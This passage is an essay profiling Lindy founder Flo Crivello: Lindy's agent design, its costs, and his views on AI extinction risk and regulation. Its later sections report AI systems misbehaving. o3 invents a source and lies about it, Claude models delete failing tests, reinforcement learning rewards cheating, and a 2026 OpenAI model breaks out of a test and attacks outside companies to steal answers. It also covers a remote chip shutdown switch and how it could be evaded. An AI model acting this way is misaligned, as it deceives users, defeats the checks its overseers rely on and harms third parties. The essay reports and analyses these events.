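# Flo Crivello on building AI agents at Lindy while taking existential risk seriously

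## Who is Flo Crivello, and what does Lindy build?

Flo Crivello is the founder and chief executive of Lindy, a San Francisco startup that sells AI assistants and agents to businesses. Lindy builds its products on AI models that other companies train. Since 2023, Crivello has said publicly that advanced AI could kill everyone and has called for regulation that many fellow founders oppose.

Crivello is a software engineer by training. He told Notable Perspectives, a podcast from the investment firm Notable Capital, that he moved from France to San Francisco at about 20 with no money or contacts and little English. He joined Uber at 23 and stayed for five years. Infinite Curiosity Pod credits him with leading Uber Works, the company's attempt at a staffing agency. During the Covid lockdowns he started Teamflow, which sold a virtual office to remote teams. Users saw a floor plan from above,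 moved their video bubble around it, and heard only the people whose bubbles were nearby. Growth stopped once people went back to offices.

Lindy grew out of a side feature at Teamflow, a bot that recorded and summarised meetings. Teamflow's salespeople asked whether the bot could also update their customer database after each call, and then the engineers wanted it to update their task board. Crivello told Cerebral Valley's *CV Deep Dive* that by mid-2022 the team had noticed that all these chores were API calls (an API is the interface through which one program operates another), and that a language model could write them. He laid off two thirds of the staff and put the remaining money into that idea.

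A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. On its own, it can draft an email but cannot send it. An AI agent is software in which such a model chooses and carries out steps with tools such as email, calendars or a browser. At Lindy's launch, Crivello gave the example of a user asking for a half-hour meeting with someone the next day. The agent reads the user's calendar, emails the other person some free times, waits for the reply and puts the meeting in both calendars. Scaffolding is the code, written instructions ("prompts"), tools and memory around the model that make this work.

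People in the industry therefore speak of two layers. Companies in the model layer, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the models, including frontier models, the most capable general ones at a given time. Companies in the application layer build products on top of those models. "We don't build the LLM [large language model]," Crivello told Cerebral Valley around the start of 2024. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Assistant Revolution with Flo Crivello of Lindy.AI* (March 2023), he had compared Lindy to a PC maker, which buys the processor and builds the machine around it.

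The division was less clear at first than that comparison implies. In March 2023 Lindy ran mostly on OpenAI's GPT-4, but it was also fine-tuning other models, which means training them further on its own data. Crivello expected these to beat GPT-4 at Lindy's narrow job. By June 2025 Lindy had cut its fine-tuning team and become more of a pure application company than it set out to be. Open models had disappointed, and the best commercial models had become good enough that fine-tuning was only nice to have.

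### From executive assistant to shared employee

Lindy launched a week after GPT-4 as a personal executive assistant. It sorted email, drafted replies in the user's voice, managed the calendar, sent contracts and searched for job candidates. The user typed a request into a text box, and the model wrote a small program to carry it out, ran the program and then discarded it.

The first Lindy did not work well enough. In Latent Space's *Agents @ Work*, a late 2024 interview, Crivello described it as a giant prompt with a bunch of tools, and said his team had overestimated how advanced language models were. The text box was also a problem. He estimated that 60 or 70 per cent of what people typed into it meant nothing, even to a human reader.

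Lindy 2.0 put the agent "on rails" by having the user lay out its steps on screen. Suppose a company wants an agent to consult the company's help documents before answering customer-support tickets. In the old version, the user wrote that instruction in the prompt, with no guarantee that the agent would follow it. In the new version, the software searched the documents every time a ticket arrived, and the model wrote an answer after the search. Lindy's internal rule was to use "as much AI as necessary and as little as possible".

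Rails fix the order of the steps and leave the content of each step to the model. Around this time, a customer asked Lindy's own support agent for video tutorials, which did not exist. The agent sent a link to the Rick Astley music video used in the "rickrolling" prank. Staff caught the mistake before the customer clicked, found three or four earlier cases in the logs, and added a line to the prompt forbidding the agent from sending the video.

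Lindy's marketing was ahead of its product. By early 2024 the company was marketing Lindy as a "no-code" tool (users click rather than program) for building agents or "AI employees". But in Chroma's *Flo Crivello on Building Lindy.AI* (2024), recorded that May, Crivello described the current product as automation of business workflows and put the AI employee in "the very long term".

By June 2025, the retreat from open-ended agents was common knowledge among builders. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, said in his introduction to *Living Lindy* that the vast majority of agents in real use were better described as intelligent workflows, which people design and in which a model handles particular steps. Crivello said something similar about Lindy. The company had overestimated the models in its first version and had "backtracked". He still ran a few agents with hardly any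 constraints, including the one that scheduled his meetings.

He also defined an agent there, borrowing from Harrison Chase of the agent-software company LangChain, as software in which a language model decides at least part of the control flow, or what happens next. By this definition, software can be more or less of an agent, and even a rigid workflow qualifies if a model makes one choice in it. So a buyer or regulator can infer very little from the word about how much freedom the software has.

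Lindy 3.0 made the product less restrictive again. Users could describe an agent in plain words and have the software build it, and agents could use a cloud computer with a screen and mouse. Previously, agents could work only with applications that Lindy had connected.

Lindy Teammate followed in July 2026, and Crivello presented it in The Cognitive Revolution's *Lindy Teammate*. Everyone at a company talks to the same agent in Slack, the workplace chat program, and the agent draws on one shared memory. Crivello compares the change to moving from emailing Word files to working in one Google Doc. On 28 August 2026 Lindy's website had the title "The AI Teammate That Lets You Do More", according to AI Engineer's *AI assistants and workflow automation*.

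### How Teammate works

Crivello thinks models are now clever enough for most office work but lack knowledge of the office. Even John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the last century, would be less useful on his first day than an ordinary colleague who already knows the office.

Setup therefore begins with the customer connecting Slack and any document stores. Lindy then reads the whole Slack history, which for a team of 20 with years of messages is three to five million tokens. This is slow because Slack limits how fast outside programs can read. Lindy builds linked text files from what it collects, putting material from public channels in the team's files and private material in the files of the person it belongs to.

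A separate memory agent then runs about every fifteen minutes, reads what is new and updates the files. It also keeps notes on how to do this job. Crivello says it learned on its own to skip channels full of automatic log messages. The main agent sends its questions about the past to the memory agent, which records each question and how many steps the answer took. The memory agent then rearranges the files so that common questions take fewer steps.

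Users can open and edit the central text file, memory.md. A line such as "never remember this topic" goes into the memory agent's prompt on every run. Some of Lindy's staff had wanted an additional, stricter tier of privacy, but Crivello thought two tiers were enough, and those who disagreed settled for writing instructions in the file. Models follow instructions much better than they did in 2024, but an instruction still doesn't guarantee compliance, and Lindy 2.0 stopped relying on such instructions for support tickets.

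A model's context window, the text it can take in at once, can't hold millions of tokens, and filling it is expensive and confuses the agent. Lindy handles this with what it calls context buckets. If a tool returns 100,000 tokens, the main agent gets only a summary, while a sub-agent (a second run of the model) holds the full text and answers questions about it. When a conversation reaches around 200,000 tokens, the system replaces it with a summary, as most agent products do, but keeps the original in a bucket.

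The simple version of this has a flaw. Each new bucket contains the previous one, like a Russian doll, so reaching something nine buckets back takes nine model calls. Lindy instead arranges the buckets as a tree in which every node has 100 branches. Two levels down, the sums are:

$$100 \times 100 = 10{,}000 \ \text{buckets}$$

$$10{,}000 \times 200{,}000 = 2{,}000{,}000{,}000 \ \text{tokens}$$

Two model calls are enough to reach any of those two billion tokens. A tree with two branches per node would need 14 levels to hold as many buckets.

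To reach the original in two calls, though, the agent has to choose the right branch at each level from summaries, so a detail that a summary left out may be hard to find even though the original is still there. Crivello says that the agents "remember everything perfectly all the time", but this is a founder's claim about his own product, and he says Lindy has had no time to publish the method. The scale is also far beyond what most customers need at the start. Five million tokens fill 25 buckets, which fit easily on the first level. Crivello expects the volume to come from recorded meetings at large companies.

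The simplest trick Crivello recommends for making an agent more reliable is to ask it, "Are you sure?" When the agent proposes an action, such as sending an invitation, the software holds the action back and puts this question to the same model. Crivello says that this alone raises scores on Lindy's tests, though he finds it absurd that it does. Lindy has since replaced the three words with a checklist of about 10,000 tokens. He says that with the checklist, Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet model can outperform the more expensive Opus.

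Several checks run in parallel, and some involve no AI. Claude models had been getting dates wrong by one day, a serious fault in a product that schedules meetings. So Lindy makes the agent write the weekday next to every date, and a few lines of ordinary code test whether the two match. If no check flags a problem within about a second, the action goes ahead. This default is sensible for calendar invitations but less suitable for actions that are hard to undo.

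Lindy also rewrites its prompts automatically to suit new models. Crivello had expected different companies' models to become interchangeable, but each family responds differently to the same prompt. Lindy keeps more than 1,000 tests, and its staff can turn a past conversation into a new test with a click. When a major new model comes out, an agent runs the tests, revises the prompt and repeats the process to find the wording that scores best across the set, stopping when it has spent a budget of about $10,000. Crivello compares the method to GEPA, a published technique that keeps several candidate prompts with different strengths and generates new ones from them.

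Ten thousand dollars is a small price for changing suppliers, so Lindy's prompts, at least, do not tie it to any one model company. The quality of the result depends on the tests, which for now all count equally, even the trivial ones. In 2025 Lindy switched some customers to an early release of OpenAI's o3, which had scored better overall on Lindy's tests, though with a lot of variance. Those customers complained, and Lindy reversed the change the same day. Crivello said afterwards that he had limited trust in the tests. Lindy has since added more. He credits a self-improvement loop, running since about May 2026, with cutting Lindy's error rate eightfold in its first week.

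### Costs, and knowing when to ask

Teammate costs more to run than customers pay for it. When asked in July 2026 how Lindy keeps it cheaper than a human employee, Crivello said that the company had not managed to. Switching to DeepSeek, a far cheaper Chinese model, had earlier let Lindy stop subsidising its customers. But people give Teammate harder work than they gave the old assistant, and gross margins are negative again. Lindy is covering the gap with investors' money, betting that model prices will keep falling. Crivello made the same bet in 2023, when he banned talk of GPT-4's cost.

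Small technical mistakes matter a great deal at these margins. Providers charge less for recently processed text that is still in the model's cache, about a tenth of the full price by Crivello's figure. Lindy finds 85 per cent of its input in the cache, so its average input token costs 0.235 of the full price (0.85 × 0.1 + 0.15). If a careless software change lowers that share to 65 per cent, the average rises to 0.415, nearly 1.8 times as much.

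The other limit is harder to fix with money. Crivello calls the models "spiky" because they are superhuman at some things and foolish at others, with no obvious pattern. A model may write 50,000 lines of code in one go and then advise its user to leave the car at home and walk to the car wash. He says a company run by such a model would get this kind of advice 50 times a day. The agent would need to consult a person whenever it was about to do something stupid. He thinks it "almost definitionally" can't, because an agent that recognised the mistake would not be making it.

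Lindy has worked on this problem since its first week. The 2023 version was meant to weigh the model's certainty against the damage an error would do, and it asked permission before any action that changed something, such as sending an email. But OpenAI had stopped supplying the probabilities that Lindy used to measure certainty, so Lindy began training a separate model to estimate it. In 2024 a "safe mode", on by default, made the agent ask before every action with side effects. Lindy was also experimenting with making the agent stop and ask when a new task looked unlike any example the user had approved. By 2025 users could require confirmation for any step they thought risky.

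"Almost definitionally" seems a little too strong. The "Are you sure?" check works only because a model can often spot an error on a second look that it missed on the first, and the unfamiliarity measure doesn't require the model to spot the error. Both checks can still fail when the task looks ordinary and the model is wrong both times. Crivello relies on people to catch those errors, and says they will "earn their keep by plugging these holes" for as long as the models stay spiky. At Lindy, however, engineers now hardly review code changes themselves. Agents review the changes, and the engineers review the agents' review system.

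## What dangers does Crivello see in advanced AI, and what should governments do?

Crivello made his fullest case in November 2023, in the week President Biden signed an executive order on AI. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Lindy AI Founder Flo Crivello on Biden's Executive Order and AI Safety*, he said AI is a new form of life and that he means this "pretty literally". He argued that matter has kept organising itself in more complex ways since the Big Bang, from particles to atoms to molecules, and eventually to cells and animals with brains. He sees no reason for this to stop at humans, since a person is vastly more complex than a bacterium and nothing in physics rules out a being that much more complex than a person.

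In Infinite Curiosity Pod's *Evolution of intelligence, Digital life, AGI*, from late 2023, Crivello gave a rough test for life: living things grow, reproduce and evolve, and AI seems to do all three. This is generous to the AI of 2023, which relied on people to copy and improve it. But the danger depends on whether intelligence can exceed the human level, not on whether AI counts as alive, and Crivello is surely right that it can. This shows only that a far more intelligent being is possible, and such a being might be centuries away or harmless. He explains the fear by pointing out that intelligence made humans the dominant species, and that it is hard to find a cleverer species that stayed under the control of a less clever one.

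### Seed AI

Crivello thinks such a being could come soon because AI might help to build it. In the November conversation, he defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a "seed AI", one that can improve itself, with each version improving the next. He thought the usual definition, an AI as good as the average human at roughly everything, set too high a bar. A seed AI could be worse than the average engineer, as long as it was good enough at software engineering, chip design or AI research to speed up its own progress.

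Labenz objected that GPT-4 couldn't even play tic-tac-toe, but Crivello thought this didn't matter. He pictured a model's training data as a cloud of points. Inside the cloud, the model does well by filling the gaps between examples, but outside it, the model does much worse than a person. The cloud contains a lot of published AI research, so a model might do useful research without understanding very much. Good prompts can also bring a problem inside the cloud. For example, if a user asks the model to restate a specific problem in general terms, the new version is more likely to resemble something in the training data.

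Crivello's best evidence was Eureka, an Nvidia project in which GPT-4 wrote the scoring rules for training robot hands and wrote better ones than human experts did. Lindy was also writing some of its own connections to other software.

He then imagined an AI that takes a day to build its successor, which takes 20 hours to build the next, and so on down to milliseconds. Suppose every version needs five sixths of the time that the one before it needed. Then an unlimited number of versions fits into six days:

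$$24 + 20 + 16.7 + \dots = \frac{24}{1 - 5/6} = 144 \ \text{hours}$$

This works only if the fraction stays below one. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the AI's ability to find them, each version takes longer than the last and there is no explosion. Labenz mentioned an experiment, which he recalled was from Microsoft, in which researchers repeatedly ran a software-improving program on itself. The program got a lot better and then levelled off, because it couldn't change how the underlying model was trained. An AI that is "good enough" to start the loop may therefore not be able to keep it going.

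Crivello was certain that GPT-5 would be a seed AI if GPT-4 was not. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and its successors have come quickly, but weeks or months apart rather than milliseconds.

### Forecasts and their revisions

In November 2023 Crivello thought AGI would more likely than not arrive within two to eight years. He expected ASI, AI far more capable than humans, within thirty years. He thought things would probably go well, but that even a 10 per cent chance of everyone dying was reason to say "let's talk about it, please". A year later he gave 10 per cent as his own rough estimate. He also worried about too much caution, and said North Korea shows that a society can stop progress if it tries.

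He revised the forecast in June 2024, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Feeling the AGI with Flo Crivello*. He had just lost a night's sleep over *Situational Awareness*, a long essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Crivello now thought that if AGI did not arrive by about 2030 to 2032, it probably wouldn't arrive before 2040, because much of the recent progress had come from gains companies can make only once. They can't increase spending much beyond a trillion dollars for one training run, they will run short of data, and they will use up the easy improvements in scaffolding. He reckoned three to six factors of ten remained. After that, progress would depend on better chips and new model designs, which come more slowly.

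He also revised his estimate of the time between AGI and ASI. He had been undecided between a day and ten years, but now expected one to four years because AGI could multiply the amount of AI research a thousandfold. AGI in 2031 would now mean ASI by 2035, while the 2023 forecast had allowed until 2053.

In the same interview, Crivello put more weight on misuse. He borrowed an argument from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that few people want to commit mass murder and few of those have the skill, partly because educated people have better options. In this argument, AI could give everyone the skill. Crivello worried most about biological attacks and cyberattacks. In one scenario, hackers take down the power grid and the banks each time engineers restore them, until cities run out of food. He called this scenario bad but not existential.

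Crivello said a Russian hacker will adopt AI years before Bank of America does, in answer to the common argument that defenders will have AI too. His prediction seems plausible, although an AI company can shorten the gap by giving defenders access first. It can't do this once anyone can download the model, which is one reason Crivello wanted companies to stop releasing downloadable models.

### Why a libertarian wants regulation

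Crivello wanted governments to regulate AI because human extinction might be at stake, even though he expected politicians to get 90 per cent of the regulation wrong. He calls himself a libertarian and says that at Uber he saw cartels and regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. He also finds the obstacles to self-driving cars infuriating.

In a June 2023 essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the position of people who fear extinction from AI "non-scientific", as Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023) noted. He also argued that some AI executives wanted regulation to protect them from competitors. Crivello replied that OpenAI had started out worried about AI, before there was an industry to protect, and that if this was regulatory capture, it was "one hell of a plan". His reply counts against the idea that OpenAI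 invented the fear to win favourable rules, but a company's leaders can sincerely fear AI and still lobby for rules that suit the company. Crivello himself said there would "for sure" be cartels.

He also recalled that Andreessen used to cite experts who saw nothing to worry about. By 2023 many experts were worried, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. In June 2024 Crivello went further, claiming a consensus in which all of the three to five most cited researchers were raising the alarm. He wanted to ignore the "deniers" politely, the way people ignore those who deny climate change. His claim of a consensus was overstated, because Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, was publicly dismissing the danger.

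I find his other argument from that interview better, because it doesn't require anyone to be lying.

 

Crivello said AI companies can't restrain themselves. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. He thought the company made the promise sincerely but broke it in the chaos of rapid growth, and lost the team as a result. A company in a race has every reason to spend its computing power on making models more capable. He compared the situation to a laundry detergent that produces gold when people pile it up, but blows up the Earth when the pile reaches some unknown height, so there is always a reason to add one more box. He was comfortable with models 100 to 1,000 times larger, but not a million times larger.

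### Controlling the chips

Crivello disagreed with the many opponents of AI regulation who wanted governments to regulate applications and leave the training of models alone. He argued that the more damage a thing can do, the earlier the state has to step in. A government can let anyone buy a fork and just punish stabbings, but this works less well for an AR-15 rifle, and nobody would sell enriched uranium to every buyer who promised not to bomb anyone.

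Crivello said a regulator can't intervene at the application layer, because there are a thousand startups there and anyone can start another. But advanced chips depend on a few companies. Nvidia designs the chips, and TSMC makes them with machines from ASML. A regulator could stop the supply at any of the three.

The comparison with uranium is imperfect because weapons-grade uranium has few peaceful uses, while the same chips can train a dangerous model or run a calendar assistant. Regulators therefore have to limit how people use the chips, which is much harder to check than who owns them.

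Crivello's main proposal was a way to shut down every data-centre chip remotely. Each chip, such as Nvidia's H100, would contain a small receiver like the GPS chip in a phone, which he said costs about a dollar. A central authority could broadcast one signal to turn them all off at once. Laptops and phones would keep working, and because they would eventually become as powerful as an H100, he expected the scheme to give alignment researchers only a few more years. Ideally, a system that detects an out-of-control artificial superintelligence would trigger the shutdown automatically.

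He admitted that he had no idea how to build the detector and hadn't seen much research on the switch. The signal might also come too late, or the ASI might hack the chips or the satellites first. Satellite signals barely reach inside buildings, and an owner could block them. Chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission would solve this, but then a fault in the permission system could shut down hospitals and banks. Either design would give whoever controls the switch enormous power, which a libertarian would not usually want a government to have.

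The most extreme version of the idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who would enforce a limit on chip clusters with airstrikes. Crivello called this "directionally correct". In June 2024 he also proposed a Manhattan Project for alignment, with tens of billions of dollars in public money and perhaps a rule that companies spend as much on alignment as on training, though he suspected that money would not help very much.

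In 2023 Crivello was optimistic that China would cooperate on such a limit, because game theory suggests that a few players who deal with each other repeatedly can learn to cooperate. If China didn't, America could put the shutdown receiver in the chips it exports, or stop exporting them. But cooperation in a repeated game depends on the players expecting more rounds. If AGI leads to ASI within one to four years, as Crivello came to believe, the first country to reach ASI may not need to deal with the other again. By June 2025 he was saying that China must not win the race. In July 2026 he still expected a deal, because he thought both countries would see it as in their interest.

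### The executive order and SB 1047

Biden's order required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, and to share their safety test results. Crivello was "pleasantly surprised" that the rules made sense, though he told Infinite Curiosity Pod that he didn't know the order well enough to judge the details. He saw that a threshold based on computing power would miss capable models that needed less of it. He also said nobody would solve alignment by asking companies for reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

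California's SB 1047 went further and would have required developers of large models, and the companies that supply their computing power, to take precautions against catastrophic harm, according to the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter with the startup investor Y Combinator warning that it could "kill California tech", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

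Crivello also supported SB 1047, but later than he remembers. In late 2024 he told Latent Space that he had come out for the bill "a year and a half ago", around the middle of 2023. Its sponsors didn't introduce it until 7 February 2024, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). He may have been thinking of the earlier fight over an open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI training, which he debated on 31 March 2023 in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI open letter debate, pausers + what scares us*. In June 2024 Labenz said that both of them were inclined to back the bill as a starting point, and Crivello called it exactly the kind of conversation that needed to happen. Andreessen, who had helped Crivello find an audience on Twitter, blocked him there for speaking up about AI safety.

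Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that the bill gave the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only large, expensive models and applied regardless of whether anyone was using them for something risky. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes both objections. Crivello's uranium comparison answers the objection about use, since a sufficiently dangerous model is a problem before anyone deploys it. The objection about size is harder for him to answer, because he had made much the same point about the executive order.

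Newsom signed a lighter successor, SB 53, in 2025. The California State Senate listed startup founders among the bill's supporters. Crivello had predicted in June 2024 that serious regulation would come only after a catastrophe, a "9/11 of AI".

### Cheating models and the July 2026 incident

By June 2025 Crivello thought the world was mostly on track for the worst case. He told The Cognitive Revolution that OpenAI's o3 was "lying through its teeth". When he asked it for a source, it cited a paper that didn't support the claim. When he objected, it said it had heard the claim in a corridor at a seminar. Claude models cheated at programming, and might delete a failing test when asked to fix it.

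Crivello connected this to an old fear about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results. The model may learn any trick that earns the reward, including cheating. The first chatbots learned mostly by imitating text, so the warning seemed out of date until companies began using much more reinforcement learning to improve reasoning and coding, and the cheating appeared. Crivello said this should move people "a couple of points" towards the pessimists. That seems about right, since a deleted test shows that training can reward the wrong thing but doesn't show that a model will seek power.

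He also gave two reasons for hope. First, he thought Anthropic and others were making good progress on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Second, little had gone wrong so far. Had he seen the models of 2025 in 2019 or 2020, he would have predicted chaos, and he "would have been wrong". Lindy's customers had not reported any such behaviour from o3. He suspected that people were slow to exploit new technology, but allowed that he might be missing something deeper about the world.

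In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked outside companies to steal the test's answers, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Crivello called it the most concerning incident so far and said that some of his friends at the AI companies were panicking. He summed up the situation as "we have AGI, we're in takeoff, and we've not figured out alignment".

The date falls within the window he gave in 2023, but at that time he used "AGI" to mean a seed AI. In 2026 he said the term had stopped meaning anything because the models' abilities were so uneven. His statement about alignment doesn't depend on the definition, and the incident directly supports it. The model was pursuing a test score, as the programming models had been, but this time it had the skill to break into other companies to get it.

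## Why does Crivello keep building, and does the reasoning hold?

In late 2024, a host of Latent Space asked Crivello why anyone who worries about AI safety would build AI. The host offered one possible answer, that building makes AI safer because the worried person is involved. Crivello didn't take it. His own answer comes down to four claims:

1. There is about a 10 per cent chance that AI ends in catastrophe.
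2. In the other 90 per cent, people get a "pure utopia" without disease or scarcity.
3. It would be silly to refuse the utopia for fear of the catastrophe.
4. The danger lies at the model layer, and he struggles to see how a product like Lindy could cause it.

The 10 per cent is his P(doom), his rough estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or something as bad. He said he couldn't really quantify it. He also admitted that his claim about layers is "very self-serving". One of the hosts said the subject could take hours, and they ended the interview without testing the argument. Most of the objections to it therefore come from analysis, not from an interviewer.

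Crivello also has more ordinary reasons to build. He expects AI agents to create trillions of dollars of value within a few years. In a July 2026 conversation with The Cognitive Revolution, he said both that nobody had figured out alignment and that the work was "so much fun". His team could have a big idea and see it in the product two hours later.

Crivello also thought the danger was further off when he started Lindy. At its launch in March 2023, he told The Cognitive Revolution that there was a low but non-zero chance of AGI going very wrong, and he placed existential risk in the "very long term". By that November, he thought AGI would more likely than not arrive within eight years. So in his 2024 argument, he was defending a company he had founded when he was less worried. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, though it doesn't make it wrong.

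### The odds

Crivello's odds of 10% for extinction and 90% for utopia add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a future in between. Yet he has described such futures himself. In November 2023 he expected things to go well apart from "civilizational disruption", and in his 2024 scenario, hackers keep taking down the power grid and people in cities starve, but humanity survives. He may mean that the world reaches utopia after the disruption. But people would have to live through it, and very few of them could still own an economy without scarcity.

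The 10 per cent may also be out of date, since his remarks in 2025 and 2026 sound like a higher number. This matters less than it seems to. Let $p$ be the probability of catastrophe, $U$ the value of the good future and $D$ the harm of the bad one. The expected value of the future is then:

$$E = (1-p)\,U - p\,D$$

Suppose a company makes the good future slightly better, by $\Delta U$, and the catastrophe slightly more likely, by $\Delta p$. For small changes, it does more good than harm if:

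$$(1-p)\,\Delta U > \Delta p\,(U + D)$$

Raising $p$ from 10 to 50 per cent cuts the left side by less than half. The size of the company's contribution to the good future relative to its contribution to the risk matters much more, and neither contribution can be inferred from the odds for the whole world.

Crivello's third claim has a similar problem. Humanity might be silly to refuse utopia, but Crivello can't refuse it on humanity's behalf, because other companies would go on building assistants if he closed Lindy. He told Latent Space that he was adding a "small brick" to a giant castle. If his contribution is too small to affect the danger, it is presumably also too small to affect the utopia. He can count it towards the utopia alone only if Lindy's kind of work adds nothing to the danger, so the argument depends almost entirely on the claim about layers.

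### Does the danger stay at the model layer?

In November 2023 Crivello told The Cognitive Revolution that the gap between GPT-4 and AGI was engineering, not research, and that it "sits outside the model". He thought GPT-4 already supplied the reasoning, and that better prompts and software around it could supply the rest. He compared this to Bitcoin, which combined technologies that had existed for years. By AGI he meant a seed AI, one that can improve itself, and one early sign he saw was that Lindy was writing some of its own code. If he was right, Lindy was working on the dangerous part of AGI by building software around GPT-4.

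He described Lindy's work in much the same way in June 2024. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Lindy did what Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling" in *Situational Awareness*, which means removing the limits that stop a model from using its full ability. Lindy was building long-term memory, planning, a layer that checks the agent's work, and a way to break large goals into smaller ones. He said such layers make GPT-3 roughly as capable as GPT-4, and GPT-4 roughly as capable as GPT-5.

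He was probably talking up his product. An agent could schedule meetings as well as GPT-5 would without matching it at other tasks. But if the claim is even partly true, limiting the size of models doesn't limit what people can do with them.

Crivello's case against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, depends on the same idea. He cited Medprompt, a Microsoft project in which a carefully engineered prompt let GPT-4 beat models with special medical training. A company might therefore release a model that seems safe, and six months later someone working outside the model layer might find the prompt that makes it dangerous. No interviewer compared this argument with his defence of Lindy, but I can't see how both can be fully right.

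By late 2024, Crivello credited an agent's performance almost entirely to the model. When the Latent Space hosts asked what mattered most in designing an agent, he said "the model" four times in a row. He had once believed in elaborate systems in which one part generates ideas and another criticises them, but had since accepted the "bitter lesson", AI researcher Rich Sutton's observation that methods that use more computing power tend to outperform others in the end.

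Lindy's own history supports this. In 2022 a model could take in only about 4,000 tokens at once, so the team spent a lot of time working out what to cut. Larger context windows made that work worthless. For every proposed feature, the team now asks whether improvements in the models will make it better "while we sleep". If the model matters this much, Lindy mainly adds convenience, and the claim about layers looks much more plausible.

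The July 2026 incident is also evidence for Crivello's side. An OpenAI model attacked outside companies during OpenAI's own test, and no application company had any part in it.

But in June 2025 he told The Cognitive Revolution that he was still deciding whether scaffolding would become more or less important relative to the model. Two advances would favour one big model with little around it. One is a form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each part of a text to the others, that needs much less computation. The other is a model that adjusts how much of itself it uses for each task. Without them, he was "very bullish" on scaffolding.

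Labenz suggested that once models no longer need scaffolding to help them, the software around them might eventually serve to limit what they do. Lindy's fixed workflows and confirmation steps already limit mistakes, but they do much less to prevent misuse. In the same interview, Labenz asked whether Lindy relied on the underlying models to refuse bad requests. Crivello pointed to the setting that makes an agent ask for confirmation, and said "we trust the users a lot on that". But the person who confirms the action is the one who asked for it, so confirmation is a weak safeguard against the danger Crivello had warned of a year earlier, that AI would give everyone the skill to do great harm.

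### Training a model for each user

An idea that Crivello raised in July 2026 would blur the line further. Teammate keeps its memories in text files, and he called this "a little bit of a hack" because memory seems to belong in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. With unlimited resources, he would train a LoRA for every user. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If $W$ is one of the model's tables of weights, the new table is:

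$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ is tall and narrow, and $A$ is short and wide. Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they contain only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. This small size makes a separate LoRA for each user conceivable, and Lindy could retrain each one every day or every week. Crivello said that storing them all would not be a problem, but that swapping them in and out while the model runs and building the training pipeline would both be hard. He expected someone, possibly one of the frontier labs, to do it within six months.

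Lindy would then be training models, if only in a small way. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards, even if learning a user's calendar habits is unlikely to give it dangerous new abilities. Crivello said in June 2024 that removing safeguards from an open-weight model was trivial. The original developer's safety tests would not cover thousands of slightly different versions, so Lindy would need to test them. Crivello thinks the last step in this direction is a model that keeps training while people use it, which he expects to be "crazy and scary".

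Part of the problem is that Crivello makes two different claims about layers. His case for controlling chips was that a regulator can watch a few suppliers but not a thousand startups. That is a good reason to regulate the model layer, but it doesn't show that the startups add no danger, just as the ease of controlling uranium doesn't make bomb casings harmless. He could defend the narrower claim that Lindy doesn't create frontier models, and that a government that fears them should start with the companies that do. But Lindy does make existing models better at acting in the world, and he has at times thought that this ability was most of what they lacked.

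### Who pays for the training?

Even if all the danger comes from training, someone has to pay for it. In *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek* (2026), Lindy engineer Bruno Škvorc writes that the AI labs' billions in revenue have "to come from somewhere", and that application companies contribute a lot of it through their infrastructure bills. Crivello said in July 2026 that Lindy had long spent many times its payroll on running models, including for customers' use.

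He has also explained why the labs would race even if China weren't competing. In June 2024 he said that automating all knowledge work would be cheap at 10 trillion dollars, and that investors would happily put up the money. Lindy sells this kind of automation, so each paying customer is a small piece of evidence that the 10 trillion would be well spent.

Labenz applied a version of this objection to himself in that episode. He called himself an "adoption accelerationist" and a "hyperscaling pauser", meaning he wanted people to use existing models much more and companies to stop building far larger ones. Someone at the research group Epoch had questioned whether this was coherent, since larger models are easier to use and therefore more useful. Labenz also admitted that wide adoption exposes the limits of current models, which encourages companies to build bigger ones. He thought that training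 models for narrow jobs might avoid this problem, because a model that is excellent at legal briefs and mediocre at everything else is valuable without being very dangerous.

Crivello doubted that anyone would stop there. After the AI doctor and the AI lawyer, people would want the model that cures cancer, and he expected the temptation to grow with each success. He was talking about the labs, but successful products like his own help make the next model tempting.

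The best reply is that one small customer changes very little. If an application company spent 10 million dollars a year with labs that earned 50 billion between them, it would provide one five-thousandth of their revenue. If it shut down, many of its customers would go to a rival that buys from the same labs, so the labs would lose even less. This seems right to me, and it means Crivello would do almost nothing to slow the race by quitting. But it doesn't show that application companies' combined spending is harmless, because thousands of founders can each make the same argument. A rule that binds all of them would avoid this problem, and Crivello does at least campaign for rules.

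Lindy's payments to the American labs have also shrunk. In May and June 2026 it moved most of its model traffic to DeepSeek, which cut the cost of that traffic by about 90 per cent, according to Škvorc. Lindy made the change to save money, not to slow anyone down. Crivello says competition forces him to use DeepSeek, but he did not offer that as a reason for founding Lindy. The change may not slow the labs much. Škvorc expects cheap models to reduce their margins on routine work, while the most capable model still earns a large premium. That premium gives a lab another reason to reach the frontier first.

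### Prank links and lost jobs

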